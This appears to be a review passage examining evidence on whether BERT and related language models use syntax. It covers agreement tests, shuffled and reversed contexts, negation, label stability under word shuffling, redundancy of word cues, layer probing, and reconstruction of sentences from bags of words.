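In the meaningless sentences, random words of the same grammatical form replaced the original content words. Accuracy was no better when these sentences had no distractors (84% and 80%), so distractors don't explain the drop. On ordinary sentences, BERT's predictions probably depend partly on which nouns and verbs tend to occur together. Still, 80% or more is well above chance, and a recurrent network had reached 74% on a similar test.

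BERT also had an advantage over the recurrent networks because it received the words after the gap. Goldberg excluded "is" and "are" from the tests on Wikipedia and meaningless sentences because the noun that follows them can reveal the number of the subject. Other cues may remain, such as a French determiner that shows the number of a masked noun. That example comes from *Does BERT agree?* (2019), which extended the tests to more languages and kinds of agreement. BERT did well overall in those tests, but slightly worse as the distance between the agreeing words and the number of distractors grew.

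Agreement has remained a strength of these models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. On BLiMP, the benchmark of sentence pairs, median accuracy was above 85% in every agreement category but below 75% in several categories that involve meaning as well as form. RoBERTa-large had the best overall score among the models with complete results.

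### Shuffled and shortened contexts

The evidence against this picture came mainly from Ettinger. Rogers and colleagues summarized her results as showing that BERT's predictions "were not altered", but her tables don't support that.

Ettinger took her items from psycholinguistic experiments and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the word people most often gave. The first set has 34 two-sentence items that test common sense. In one, a man catches a pass and scores a touchdown, and the next sentence ends with "a good game of ___", where people expect "football". Ettinger shuffled the first sentence in 100 random ways and averaged the results. Separately, she cut the second sentence to the two words before the gap, in this case "game of".

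The second set has 88 sentences in 44 pairs, such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served". To test whether BERT needed both nouns, she replaced the object ("customer") with "one", the subject ("waitress") with "other", or both.

| Version of the input | Base, first guess | Large, first guess | Base, top five | Large, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, intact | 23.5% | 35.3% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
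| First sentence shuffled | 14.1% | 17.4% | 36.1% | 39.2% |
| Second sentence cut | 14.7% | 17.6% | 35.3% | 32.4% |
| Shuffled and cut | 8.1% | 10.0% | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| Roles, intact | 14.8% | 13.6% | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| Object replaced | 12.5% | 5.7% | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| Subject replaced | 12.5% | 6.8% | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Both replaced | 9.1% | 4.5% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Every alteration lowered every score. Shuffling or cutting the commonsense items halved BERT-large's first-guess accuracy, and replacing either noun in the role items roughly halved it too. The Primer's summary is most accurate for BERT-base on the role items, where replacing one noun made little difference. Ettinger herself concluded that BERT uses word order and the more distant content of the sentence.

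BERT still predicted the right word in some scrambled or cut items because a single other word was enough to suggest it. "Checkmate" suggests "chess" wherever it appears in a sentence, as "touchdown" does "football" and "stone-washed" does "jeans". When an item had no such word, BERT often failed even on the intact text. In one item, a man who wants to cut lumber for shelves asks to borrow something from his neighbour, and BERT-large's first prediction was "car".

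The test sets are very small. Among 34 items, the fall from 35.3% to 17.6% is a loss of six correct answers. On the 88 role items, replacing the object reduced correct first guesses by seven for BERT-large and two for BERT-base. This is weak evidence that the larger model depends more on both nouns, although the top-five scores show the same pattern, with losses of 17 and one. The sets are large enough to refute a claim that nothing changes, but too small to estimate the size of the change precisely.

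Not all of these drops in accuracy bear on syntax. Cutting a sentence or replacing a noun removes content, which would lower accuracy even in a model that ignored word order. Shuffling keeps the words but breaks up short familiar phrases along with the grammatical relations. *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which reproduced Ettinger's BERT results and extended her tests to other models, found that removing just the full stop after the gap did more damage than these larger changes. BERT's top-five accuracy on the commonsense items fell from 52.9% to 3%, probably because BERT then predicts punctuation in the final position. A large drop in accuracy therefore doesn't, by itself, measure how much syntax a model uses.

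### Reversing who did what

Ettinger's reversal test is more informative because it keeps the words the same. "Which customer the waitress had served" and "which waitress the customer had served" differ only in word order, so a model that ignored order would give "served" the same probability in both. BERT-base gave the verb a higher probability in the appropriate context in 75.0% of items, and BERT-large did so in 86.4%. Chance would be 50%, and both scores are too far above it to be luck, even if only the 44 pairs count as independent observations.

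The effect was often small. When Ettinger required the two probabilities to differ by more than 0.01, the scores fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. In the human data, the average difference was 0.233. But a fixed margin penalises verbs that have a low probability under BERT in either order. A verb with a probability of 0.005 in the right context and 0.001 in the wrong one would fail, even though it was five times as likely in the right context.

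Some large changes in probability also left the top prediction unchanged. Both models ranked "served" first in both contexts of the waitress example, although its probability was higher in the appropriate one by 0.37 for BERT-base and 0.6 for BERT-large. When the sentence had the girl acting on the bear, BERT-base still listed "killed" and "bitten" among its top five verbs, but BERT-large did not. Because the models can tell the two word orders apart, Ettinger attributes such errors to weak knowledge of events or of what the roles imply.

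This shows that the predictions depend on word order, but the model may not need a whole syntax tree to make them. In each sentence, the noun just before "had" names who acts, so a model could succeed by matching the verb to that noun. The agreement tests are better evidence of structure because many of their sentences separate the subject from the verb.

Later work has not settled how well these results generalise. Lialin and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large's top five predictions included the expected verb in 55.7% of the role items, compared with 37.5% for BERT-large. On the reversal test, though, RoBERTa-large scored only 56.8% in their table, barely above chance. In the same table, it ranked the expected commonsense word above two inappropriate ones in 29.4% of items, but in another table that word was among its top five predictions 82.4% of the time. Those figures are hard to reconcile,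 so the apparent weakness may come from the scoring.

Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, used the text generator GPT-3 to build a set of 1,500 role sentences. They calculated that the new set had a 72% chance of detecting a real difference between the two best models, compared with 26% for Ettinger's set. BERT-large's top-five accuracy fell from 37.5% on the old set to 21.5% on the new one. But human annotators' first guesses matched the expected verb only 10% of the time, compared with 9.1% for BERT-large, and the annotators hardly agreed with each other. Many of the new sentences evidently allow too many verbs for accuracy to be a useful measure. Some pairs also have the same expected verb in both orders, so the researchers couldn't measure sensitivity to the reversal itself.

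### Scrambling the sentence that contains the gap

Ettinger shuffled only the sentence before the one with the gap. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, scrambled the sentence with the gap itself. They tested mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on about 300 sentences in each of five languages. They masked one content word per sentence and checked whether the model's first guess was exactly that word. The results for English were as follows.

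| Alteration | Words that changed position | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 21.9% | 30.3% |
| Content words shuffled, function words fixed | 16.0% | 12.3% | 16.6% |
| Heads swapped with a dependent | 45.5% | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| All words shuffled | 90.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Full scrambling also brought accuracy close to zero in German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. This is strong evidence that a masked language model does not treat its input as an unordered collection of words. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) supports this conclusion with a test in which a model pretrained on normal text assigned hidden words the highest probability when the sentences were in their natural order.

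It is less clear what the collapse shows about syntax. Scrambling moves the gap along with the other words, so "the scientist analyzed the books yesterday" can become "yesterday the the scientist books ___". Even a model with perfect grammar might not choose "analyzed" there. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that scrambling doesn't separate the effect of losing word order from the effect of losing a well-formed sentence.

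In English, swapping heads with their dependents did more damage than shuffling content words, but it also moved almost three times as many words. Relative to the number of words moved, the content-word shuffle did more damage. So although the swap looks like a more direct test, the comparison does not isolate the effect of breaking dependency links.

Russian marks many grammatical relations with case endings, which survive scrambling. Yet scrambling lowered mBERT's accuracy in Russian from 27.6% to 0.8%. One might expect a smaller loss if the model could recover relations from the endings alone. However, random scrambling also separates words within phrases that even a language with flexible word order usually keeps together.

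### Negation

BERT's clearest failure in Ettinger's study concerned the word "not". She compared the probabilities BERT gave "bird" and "tree" as completions of sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". Both sizes of BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negative ones.

This result has more to do with meaning than with syntax, although Rogers and colleagues presented it as evidence against BERT's syntactic knowledge. "A robin is not a bird" and "A robin is not a tree" are both grammatical and have the same dependency structure. A model could represent that structure perfectly, including the link from "not", and still not favor "tree" over "bird". To favor "tree", it must also represent how "not" affects the truth of a sentence. BERT did respond to a grammatical cue in these items, mostly predicting words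 that begin with a consonant after "a" and with a vowel after "an".

Words such as "ever" give a more syntactic test of negation, because they are normally acceptable only within the scope of a negative or another word that permits them. The Primer reports that BERT is better at detecting "ever" and the words that permit it than at detecting when "ever" falls outside their scope.

Pretraining also gives a model little reason to learn the difference between true and false sentences. It rewards predicting words that occur in the text, and people rarely write about what a robin is not. Ettinger got different results with sentences that people would be more likely to say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". She tested only eight negative sentences of this kind and eight less natural ones. BERT-base gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in seven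 of the natural sentences (87.5%), and BERT-large did so in all eight. With the less natural sentences, the score returned to 0%. She suspects that the natural statements are more frequent in the training data.

BERT looks more sensitive to negation on larger test sets, but this doesn't necessarily mean it handles negation correctly. Shivagunde and colleagues measured how often adding "not" changed a model's top prediction. For BERT-base, the prediction changed in 16.7% of Ettinger's simple sentence pairs, and in 35.9% and 53.5% of pairs in their own two larger sets. They concluded that Ettinger's small set had made BERT look less sensitive than it is. But their measure counts any change, even when the new prediction is false. It would count an example from Ettinger as sensitivity to negation, in which BERT-large's top prediction changed from "bird" in "A robin is a ___" to "robin" in "A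 robin is not a ___".

*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) uses pairs of contexts that differ only in whether a verb is negated. The negative context rules out a particular word, and the positive one allows it. Of the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, only RoBERTa-large followed the expected pattern, while BERT-base was mostly insensitive to the negation. But all four models often ranked the forbidden word first.

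In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), ordinary BERT completes "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog", but further pretraining on two tasks about negation improved both BERT and RoBERTa on nine benchmarks. A model that answers wrongly may still register the negation internally. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found internal responses to "not" in models that predict text from left to right, even where they were too weak to correct the answer.

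## How fine-tuned models handle shuffled sentences

Shuffling the words in a sentence makes a pretrained model much worse at predicting hidden words, but it affects a fine-tuned model's choice of label much less. Between December 2020 and January 2021, three groups published experiments in which they fine-tuned models on normal text and then shuffled the words in the test sentences. On most tasks, most of the models' labels stayed the same.

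### How many labels survive

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a lighter relative of BERT, on several GLUE tasks. For each model, they kept only test examples it labelled correctly, with equal numbers of each label. They then shuffled one sentence per example, leaving its final punctuation in place. Accuracy before shuffling is therefore 100%, and a model that guessed on the shuffled examples, or gave them all the same label, would score 50%.

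The table shows the three models' average accuracy after three kinds of change. Two of the tasks have not been described yet. In MRPC, the model must decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in QNLI, whether a passage answers a question.

| Task | Single words shuffled | Groups of three words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
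| QQP | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
| QNLI | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

CoLA, the grammaticality task, is the clear exception. Its 50.7% reflects near-perfect behaviour rather than guessing, because the models correctly labelled nearly all the shuffled sentences "unacceptable". The same pretrained models can therefore detect scrambled word order when the task requires it. Shuffling also affects RTE, a small inference task, more than the rest, though the RTE figure is rough because RoBERTa's filtered test set had only 144 examples.

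Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, used a harsher shuffle, repeating it until no two neighbouring words from the original were still together. They changed only one text in each pair and counted how often RoBERTa-base kept its original label, whether or not that label was correct. It kept its label for 79.4% of pairs in MNLI, 81.1% in SNLI (an older inference dataset), 88.4% in QQP and 80.4% in MRPC, and for 84.8% of the film reviews in SST-2. Even sorting the words alphabetically left 79.1% of the MNLI labels unchanged. RoBERTa also remained confident, giving its chosen MNLI label an average probability of 95% on shuffled input, against 98% on normal input.

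Larger models were no more sensitive to the shuffle. On MNLI, BERT-base kept 76.9% of its labels and BERT-large 78.2%, while RoBERTa-large kept 81.9%.

### Why one measure reaches 98.7%

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and several other models on MNLI, then made 100 shuffled versions of each test pair. They shuffled both the premise and the hypothesis, leaving no word in its original position. RoBERTa-large labelled 90.6% of the unshuffled pairs correctly. For 98.7% of pairs, it gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version.

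The second figure, which Sinha and colleagues call Ω_max, is the share of pairs for which the model labels at least one shuffled version correctly. Average accuracy is the share of a pair's shuffled versions that the model labels correctly, averaged over all pairs. If three pairs each have 100 shuffled versions and a model labels 100, 40 and 1 of them correctly, respectively, its average accuracy is 47% but its Ω_max is 100%.

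A model that guessed at random among the three labels would do even better than RoBERTa. Its chance of at least one correct guess in 100 is

1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰,

which differs from 1 only in the eighteenth decimal place. A high Ω_max therefore cannot show that a model ignores word order. It also requires someone who already knows the right answer to pick out the successful version.

Other figures in the same study give a better idea of what happened. When RoBERTa-large had labelled the normal pair correctly, it labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly. When it had been wrong on the normal pair but right on at least one shuffled version, the share was 38.3%. Together these imply an average accuracy of about

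0.906 × 0.707 + 0.081 × 0.383 ≈ 0.67,

or 67%, where 0.081 is the difference between 98.7% and 90.6%. Shuffling thus cost the model about 23 points, but left it at twice the level of chance. A model that looked only at which words were present would have kept all of its correct labels. InferSent, an older recurrent model, came closer to that than RoBERTa did, at 84.2%.

Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 shuffled pairs. The experts scored 58.1% and 37.8%, but the comparison heavily favours the model because the sample contained only pairs that RoBERTa-large had labelled correctly. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, crowd workers labelled altered MNLI pairs with 35% accuracy, against 77% on normal pairs. But the alterations also included deleting and replacing words, so the result doesn't show how well people cope with shuffling alone.

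### A pair that keeps its label

For one MNLI pair in *UnNatural Language Inference*, RoBERTa-large predicted the correct label, entailment, both before and after the words were shuffled. The original premise is "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants", and the hypothesis is "There are boats close to bars and restaurants". After shuffling, the premise is "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily", and the hypothesis is "bars restaurants are There and to close boats".

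A simple rule would give the same result. The answer is "entailment" if at least half of the hypothesis's content words also occur in the premise. If exactly one of the two sentences contains a negative word, the answer is "contradiction" instead.

1. The content words of the hypothesis are "boats", "close", "bars" and "restaurants".
2. The premise contains "boats", "bars" and "restaurants", so the overlap is 3/4.
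3. Neither sentence contains a negative word, so the answer is entailment.

These steps ignore word order, so the shuffled pair gets the same score and label. The rule also works on another of the study's examples, in which "He and his associates weren't operating at the level of metaphor" contradicts the hypothesis that they were. The two sentences share almost all their words and only the premise contains "n't", whatever order the words are in. But the rule would wrongly label "The doctor paid the actor" as entailing "The actor paid the doctor".

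RoBERTa might not follow this rule, but Pham and colleagues found signs that it relies on similar cues. In RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on QNLI, 15 of the 144 attention heads linked matching words in the question and the passage, regardless of position. Switching these heads off reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. Most of the new errors were on pairs where the passage did not answer the question. If the model just treated matching words as evidence of an answer, removing the matches should have caused more errors on pairs where the passage did answer the question, so the heads probably have a more complicated role.

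Pham and colleagues estimated the importance of each word in film reviews by hiding words and measuring the change in RoBERTa's confidence. They looked at reviews that the model still labelled correctly after each of five different shuffles. When the most important word was in a dictionary's list of positive words, the review was positive in 174 of 174 cases. When it was in the negative list, the review was negative in 119 of 126. A word like "thrilling" is therefore enough to predict the label without using syntax.

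### How much neighbouring words matter

Shuffling may leave more structure in place than it seems to. Pham and colleagues found that moving words in groups of three preserved more labels than moving them individually, by almost ten points on RTE. A model might be using short familiar phrases that survive the shuffle.

In *Local Structure Matters Most*, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested a related idea with 50 versions of the GLUE test data, altered to different degrees. They measured local structure by how many pairs of neighbouring characters survived, and global structure by how far characters moved. For example, shuffling the words of "The scholar is typesetting" gives a local score of 0.92 out of 1, because the words remain whole. Flipping neighbouring letters to get "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig" moves the characters very little but gives a local score of 0.32.

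The models' GLUE scores closely followed the local measure and depended only weakly on the global one. Swapping 10% of letters with their neighbours hurt RoBERTa-base about as much as shuffling all the word pieces in a text. Models that read single characters behaved in much the same way, so broken vocabulary was not the whole explanation. *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022) extended the tests beyond English.

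The "local structure" in this result from Clouâtre and colleagues is mostly spelling. Their experiments show that a model needs intact words, and they suggest that much of GLUE can be solved from the words alone, in any order. The result is easy to misread as a defence of the models' syntax, and Kulmizev and Nivre cite it alongside evidence that people can process scrambled sentences if words that belong together stay close.

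Preserved phrases only partly explain why labels survive shuffling. Gupta and colleagues left no neighbouring pair of words intact and still found about 80% agreement or more on all five datasets. Sinha and colleagues grouped shuffled sentences by how many neighbouring pairs remained. Models labelled more sentences correctly when more pairs remained, but even in the group with the fewest, the pretrained models labelled about 66% correctly.

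### From nonsense back to normal sentences

A stable label on shuffled text doesn't show that the model ignored syntax in the original. Suppose a model uses syntax to identify who did what to whom when it can, and relies on shared words when it can't. Both methods lead to entailment in the boats example, so the model would give the same label after shuffling even though it had used syntax on the normal pair. Fine-tuning on normal sentences doesn't train the model to respond to scrambled ones in any particular way. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a shuffled hypothesis lies outside the inference task and has no correct label.

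Shuffling also leaves some grammatical signals intact. Kulmizev and Nivre give the example "chases the cats the dog", where an English speaker can still tell from the verb's form that the dog is doing the chasing. They conclude that shuffling experiments cannot establish that a model is insensitive to syntax.

Some tasks also have a natural answer for nonsense. "Not a duplicate" is a reasonable label for a question that makes no sense, and a model that gave it to every shuffled question would keep half of its labels in the balanced tests of Pham and colleagues. Even if shuffling changed no negative labels, the share of positive labels that stayed the same must be at least twice the accuracy minus 100%. That gives at least 51% for RTE, 66% for QQP, 68% for MRPC and 79% for QNLI, but only 1% for CoLA. The default label therefore can't explain the whole effect on the other four tasks, though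 it makes the headline figures look more dramatic than they are.

Swapping two nouns avoids some of these problems because the result is usually still grammatical. In one QNLI example, Pham and colleagues changed a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions into "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" RoBERTa still predicted, with a probability of 0.99, that the passage contained the answer. This is better evidence against the use of syntax than any shuffled sentence. The overall figures for noun swaps are harder to interpret because Pham and colleagues kept the original labels without checking whether each swap should have changed them. Swapping two nouns in a film review, for instance, rarely changes whether the review is positive or negative.

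Another experiment shuffles the fine-tuning data instead and tests on normal sentences. When Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on shuffled pairs, it reached 87.7% on MNLI, compared with 90.6% after normal fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues found a similarly small loss for RoBERTa-base. The models were pretrained on normal word order, so they could still have made some use of it at test time. But shuffling the fine-tuning data lowered accuracy by only about three points, which suggests that models gain little on this task from learning how syntax bears on the answer.

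Kulmizev and Nivre point out that the two sides drew different conclusions from similar results. Pham and colleagues mainly blamed GLUE for not requiring syntax, while Sinha and colleagues concluded that the models do not "know syntax" as people do. The CoLA result favours the first reading because it shows that the pretrained models can use word order when the labels depend on it. A result on ANLI, a set of inference problems written to be difficult for existing models, also favours that reading. RoBERTa-base kept only 57.7% of its correct labels after the ANLI sentences were shuffled, though this is still above the 33.3% expected by chance.

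### Training models to notice

If models can detect scrambled text, further training should be able to make them reject it. Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label and fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on a mixture of normal examples and ones that were shuffled, shortened or otherwise corrupted.

| Task | Normal accuracy before | Normal accuracy after | Invalid input detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3% | 85.4% | 97.1% |
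| SNLI | 90.9% | 90.9% | 98.4% |
| QQP | 90.7% | 90.1% | 95.2% |
| MRPC | 89.5% | 88.7% | 99.8% |
| SST-2 | 94.0% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

Their abstract describes this as robustness without a drop in performance, but the MNLI score fell by almost two points. The model also learned something fairly specific. After training on shuffled examples alone, it detected over 99% of alphabetically sorted or reversed sentences but only 33% of sentences with words deleted.

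In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) used a similar method with BERT. Their models flagged at least 92% of shuffled inputs in every inference, grammaticality and open question-answering test. They wrongly flagged 0.1% to 3.2% of normal inputs. The training also made BERT somewhat less prone to the shortcuts that HANS tests for.

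Sinha and colleagues instead trained RoBERTa-large to spread its probability evenly over the three labels when a pair was shuffled. Accuracy on normal MNLI pairs was 90.8%, compared with 90.5% without this training, and Ω_max fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. A model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would have an Ω_max of about 33%, so there was little sensitivity to word order left to gain, though Sinha and colleagues saw room to bring Ω_max closer to zero.

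Pham and colleagues took a less direct approach, training RoBERTa-base to distinguish real sentences from copies with two words swapped before fine-tuning it on a task. Accuracy on shuffled RTE pairs was 64.0% with this extra step and 80.8% without it. On normal text, the step raised the average score by one point on RTE and by at most 0.14 points on the other GLUE tasks, but lowered it by 0.28 points on SST-2.

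Greater sensitivity to word order thus barely changed accuracy on normal text. A model can learn to flag shuffled sentences and still choose among the real labels by matching words, so flagging them correctly doesn't show that it has started to use syntax for the task itself.

### Newer models and restored sentences

Newer language models can be too sensitive to word order. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) tested text-generating models on Hindi maths problems, rearranging each question without changing its meaning. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 56.6% to 25.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-30B's drop from 66.3% to 62.7% is within the variation between different rearrangements. Unlike the experiments of 2020 and 2021, this one used models without task-specific fine-tuning and changes that preserved meaning. A model that had understood these questions would have given the same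 answers after the rearrangement, so a changed answer is no better proof of syntactic understanding than an unchanged one.

Some models can also repair scrambled text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) scrambled the letters within words, the kind of damage that hurt RoBERTa most, and found that GPT-4 could reduce the number of edits needed to restore the original by about 95%. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that models restore scrambled expressions more often when neighbouring characters stay together. Where models had explained the original expression well, they recovered 18.4% of scrambled versions with no neighbouring pairs of characters intact and 40.2% of those with two pairs intact.

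A model may also give a shuffled sentence the same label because it first restores the original word order, in which case it could still depend on syntax. Sinha and colleagues suspected something like this in RoBERTa, which labelled shuffled sentences correctly more often when words happened to land near the parts of speech that usually surround them.

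## How much structure the words alone reveal

The words "chef", "onion" and "chopped" have one likely reading in any order. "Doctor", "actor" and "paid" have two, and only grammar shows who paid whom. If most sentences are like the first example, their syntax seldom adds information that the words don't already give. A model could then answer most questions without using syntax, and shuffling a sentence would remove little that the model needs.

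### Guessing the subject from three words

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, estimated how often the words alone reveal who did what. They took clauses from real text, reduced each to its subject, verb and object, and removed the endings that show case or agreement. Participants saw the verb and the two nouns, with the nouns in random order, and chose the noun that named the doer. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

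In four English versions of the experiment, with about 80 participants each, average accuracy ranged from 88.0% to 89.7%. It was 86.7% among 79 speakers of Russian, which marks roles mostly with case endings. The easiest clauses had a living subject and a lifeless object, as in "guys cooked food". Clauses with two living nouns were harder because either noun could just as plausibly be the subject, as in "Petrarch meets Laura". The hardest clauses had a lifeless subject and a living object, as in "shops have owners".

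Mahowald and colleagues then trained small neural networks on a similar task in 30 languages, using fastText's fixed word vectors. Median accuracy was 87%. Accuracy averaged 89% for languages with case marking and 82% for those without. The words kept their endings here, so the 89% partly reflects the grammatical information in those endings.

The researchers concluded that grammar is necessary to identify the doer in at most 10–15% of clauses. That is probably too low for the clauses they tested, because some correct answers must be lucky guesses. If people knew the answer for a share *k* of the clauses and tossed a coin for the rest, an accuracy of 89% would mean

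*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.89, so *k* = 0.78,

and 22% of clauses would need grammar. The results for individual clauses also suggest a figure above 10%. Depending on the version, between 15% and 21% of the English clauses had an accuracy of 80% or less.

On the other hand, the experiment left out clauses with pronouns, which made up about 85% of the English sample. In two thirds of those, a form such as "they" or "them" reveals the role. Mahowald and colleagues estimated that English speakers could do without word order in

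0.15 × 0.88 + 0.85 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.88) ≈ 0.947,

or about 95% of clauses. This is an estimate for word order only. A model that treats "them" as an object is still using a grammatical cue. The study also covers a single relation, and a long sentence contains many others that may be harder to guess.

### Why average accuracy can't show whether a model uses syntax

Suppose two models have to name the doer in 1,000 clauses, and the words alone are enough in 950 of them. One model uses word order and gets everything right. The other ignores order, gets the 950 right and guesses on the other 50. Their scores are 100% and 97.5%. In general, if the words are enough in a share *r* of the examples and the second model's accuracy on the rest is *g*, the gap is

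(1 − *r*)(1 − *g*).

A gap this small could easily come from something else, such as better training data. A model that ignores word order but has a better vocabulary could even score higher on a real benchmark. Average accuracy on ordinary text therefore can't show whether a model uses syntax.

A sentence can test whether a model uses word order if its words alone don't favour the correct reading. In a reversible sentence such as "The doctor paid the actor", the words favour neither reading, so a model that ignored order would score about 50%. In "The onion chopped the chef", the words favour the wrong reading, so the same model would score close to zero.

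Implausible sentences therefore separate the two models more sharply, but failure on them is harder to interpret, because a model might use word order and still give more weight to plausibility. People sometimes do this too. Mahowald and colleagues cite evidence that someone who hears "the bone chewed the dog" may assume the speaker made a mistake and meant the opposite. Success on implausible sentences is good evidence that a model uses word order, while chance performance on reversible ones is good evidence that it doesn't use order for that task.

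### Subjects and objects, layer by layer

Averages can also mislead in probing. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of BERT-base and GPT-2 to tell subjects from objects using the models' word vectors. Each probe was a small network with 64 hidden units, and the training data contained 864 subjects and 864 objects, all nouns from treebank sentences. Another probe used the model's initial word vectors, before the model adds information about position.

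The researchers used that last probe to determine each noun's expected role. If it classified "chef" as a subject from the word vector alone, they counted "chef" as a typical subject. They could then separate nouns in their expected role from nouns in the opposite role, such as an inanimate noun used as a subject.

The probes were accurate at every layer of BERT for nouns in their expected role. For nouns in an unexpected role, probes on early layers mostly gave the word's usual role, and accuracy became high only past the middle layers. Most nouns in ordinary text are in their expected role, so average accuracy over all nouns was high at every layer and hid this improvement. An early layer can therefore appear to encode grammatical role when the probe mainly recovers what kind of thing the noun names.

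Papadimitriou and colleagues also swapped the subject and object of real sentences, turning "A girl raises her hand" into "A hand raises her girl". The two versions contain the same words, and only their order shows which noun is the subject. On the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy. A probe that had only memorised "hand" as a typical object would have failed on the swapped sentence, so this test avoids the main problem with flexible probes.

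To check whether BERT had encoded only how early or late a noun comes in the sentence, the researchers moved words by at most two places and trained new probes on the result. For nouns in unexpected roles, accuracy was then close to chance, so rough position alone doesn't explain the probes' success on normal word order. But a simple rule such as "the noun before the verb is the subject" could explain it, and the small moves would also disrupt that rule. The experiment shows that word order can override word meaning in BERT's vectors, but not that BERT builds a whole tree or that later layers use the role those vectors encode.

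The vector for a whole sentence reflects these roles much less clearly. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon on 94 reversible sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". In all four models, the sentence's vector was more similar to that of "the author saved the lawyer" than to that of "the author was saved by the lawyer". People instead judged sentences to be more similar when they described the same event.

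For BERT, Denning and colleagues used the vector of the classification marker, which is what a fine-tuned classifier receives. They didn't fine-tune the model, so fine-tuning could still add information about the roles to that vector. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the passive adds "was" and "by", which could change the vector regardless of who saved whom.

A second experiment used 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, including "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". A classifier had to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. Chance accuracy was 50%. The classifier mostly scored below 60% when it used sentence vectors from the four models, but it reached 79% when it used the weights from a single attention head in layer 11 of BERT. In most constructions, that head gave the giver more weight than the receiver when it updated the verb's vector.

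BERT therefore distinguishes the roles in at least some of its computations, even when the nouns alone don't reveal them. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence vectors may also contain this information, despite the weak result, in a form their classifier could not detect. They also leave open whether the attention head affects BERT's predictions.

### Rebuilding sentences from a bag of words

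In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Malkin, Lanka and colleagues (2021) tested how much of a sentence's order its words determine. They tried to reconstruct sentences from their words alone, using GPT-2 to score possible orders and searching for the most probable one.

The search starts with the words in random order. At each step it cuts the sentence in three to five places, which may include the two ends, and rearranges the pieces. For example, moving the first word of "onion the chef chopped the" to the end gives "the chef chopped the onion". There are too many rearrangements to score in full, so the search uses GPT-2's word-by-word probabilities to pick 128 promising ones. GPT-2 then scores each in full, and the search keeps the best if it is more probable than the current order. It stops after 128 steps without improvement.

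Malkin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on normal GLUE data and tested it on sentences in their original order, a random order and the order the search had found. The table's last column is calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Task | Original order | Random order | Reconstructed order | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% | 76% |
| QNLI | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 73% |
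| RTE | 64.8% | 56.5% | 64.8% | 100% |
| MRPC | 83.6% | 73.1% | 81.0% | 75% |
| SST-2 | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% | 47% |

On four of these five tasks, reconstruction restored about three quarters or more of the lost accuracy. The search had no information about the original order, so everything it restored came from the words and from what GPT-2 had learned about English. Malkin and colleagues make a stronger claim, that words alone account for at least 95% of the accuracy on inference tasks. That figure includes the third of MNLI labels that guessing would get right. Counting only accuracy above chance, it is about 91%.

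The results were different on CoLA, the grammaticality task. The correlation between BERT's labels and the correct ones fell from 0.58 to almost zero when the words were in random order, and recovered only to 0.39. The words in many of CoLA's sentences cannot be arranged grammatically. In other sentences, rearranging the words may correct the error that made the sentence unacceptable.

The drop in performance from shuffling also varies between studies. Hessel and Schofield, in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, report a loss of only 4% on QNLI, compared with 16 points in the table. GLUE also does not represent all language tasks. *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* (2022) found that various tasks outside it require word order.

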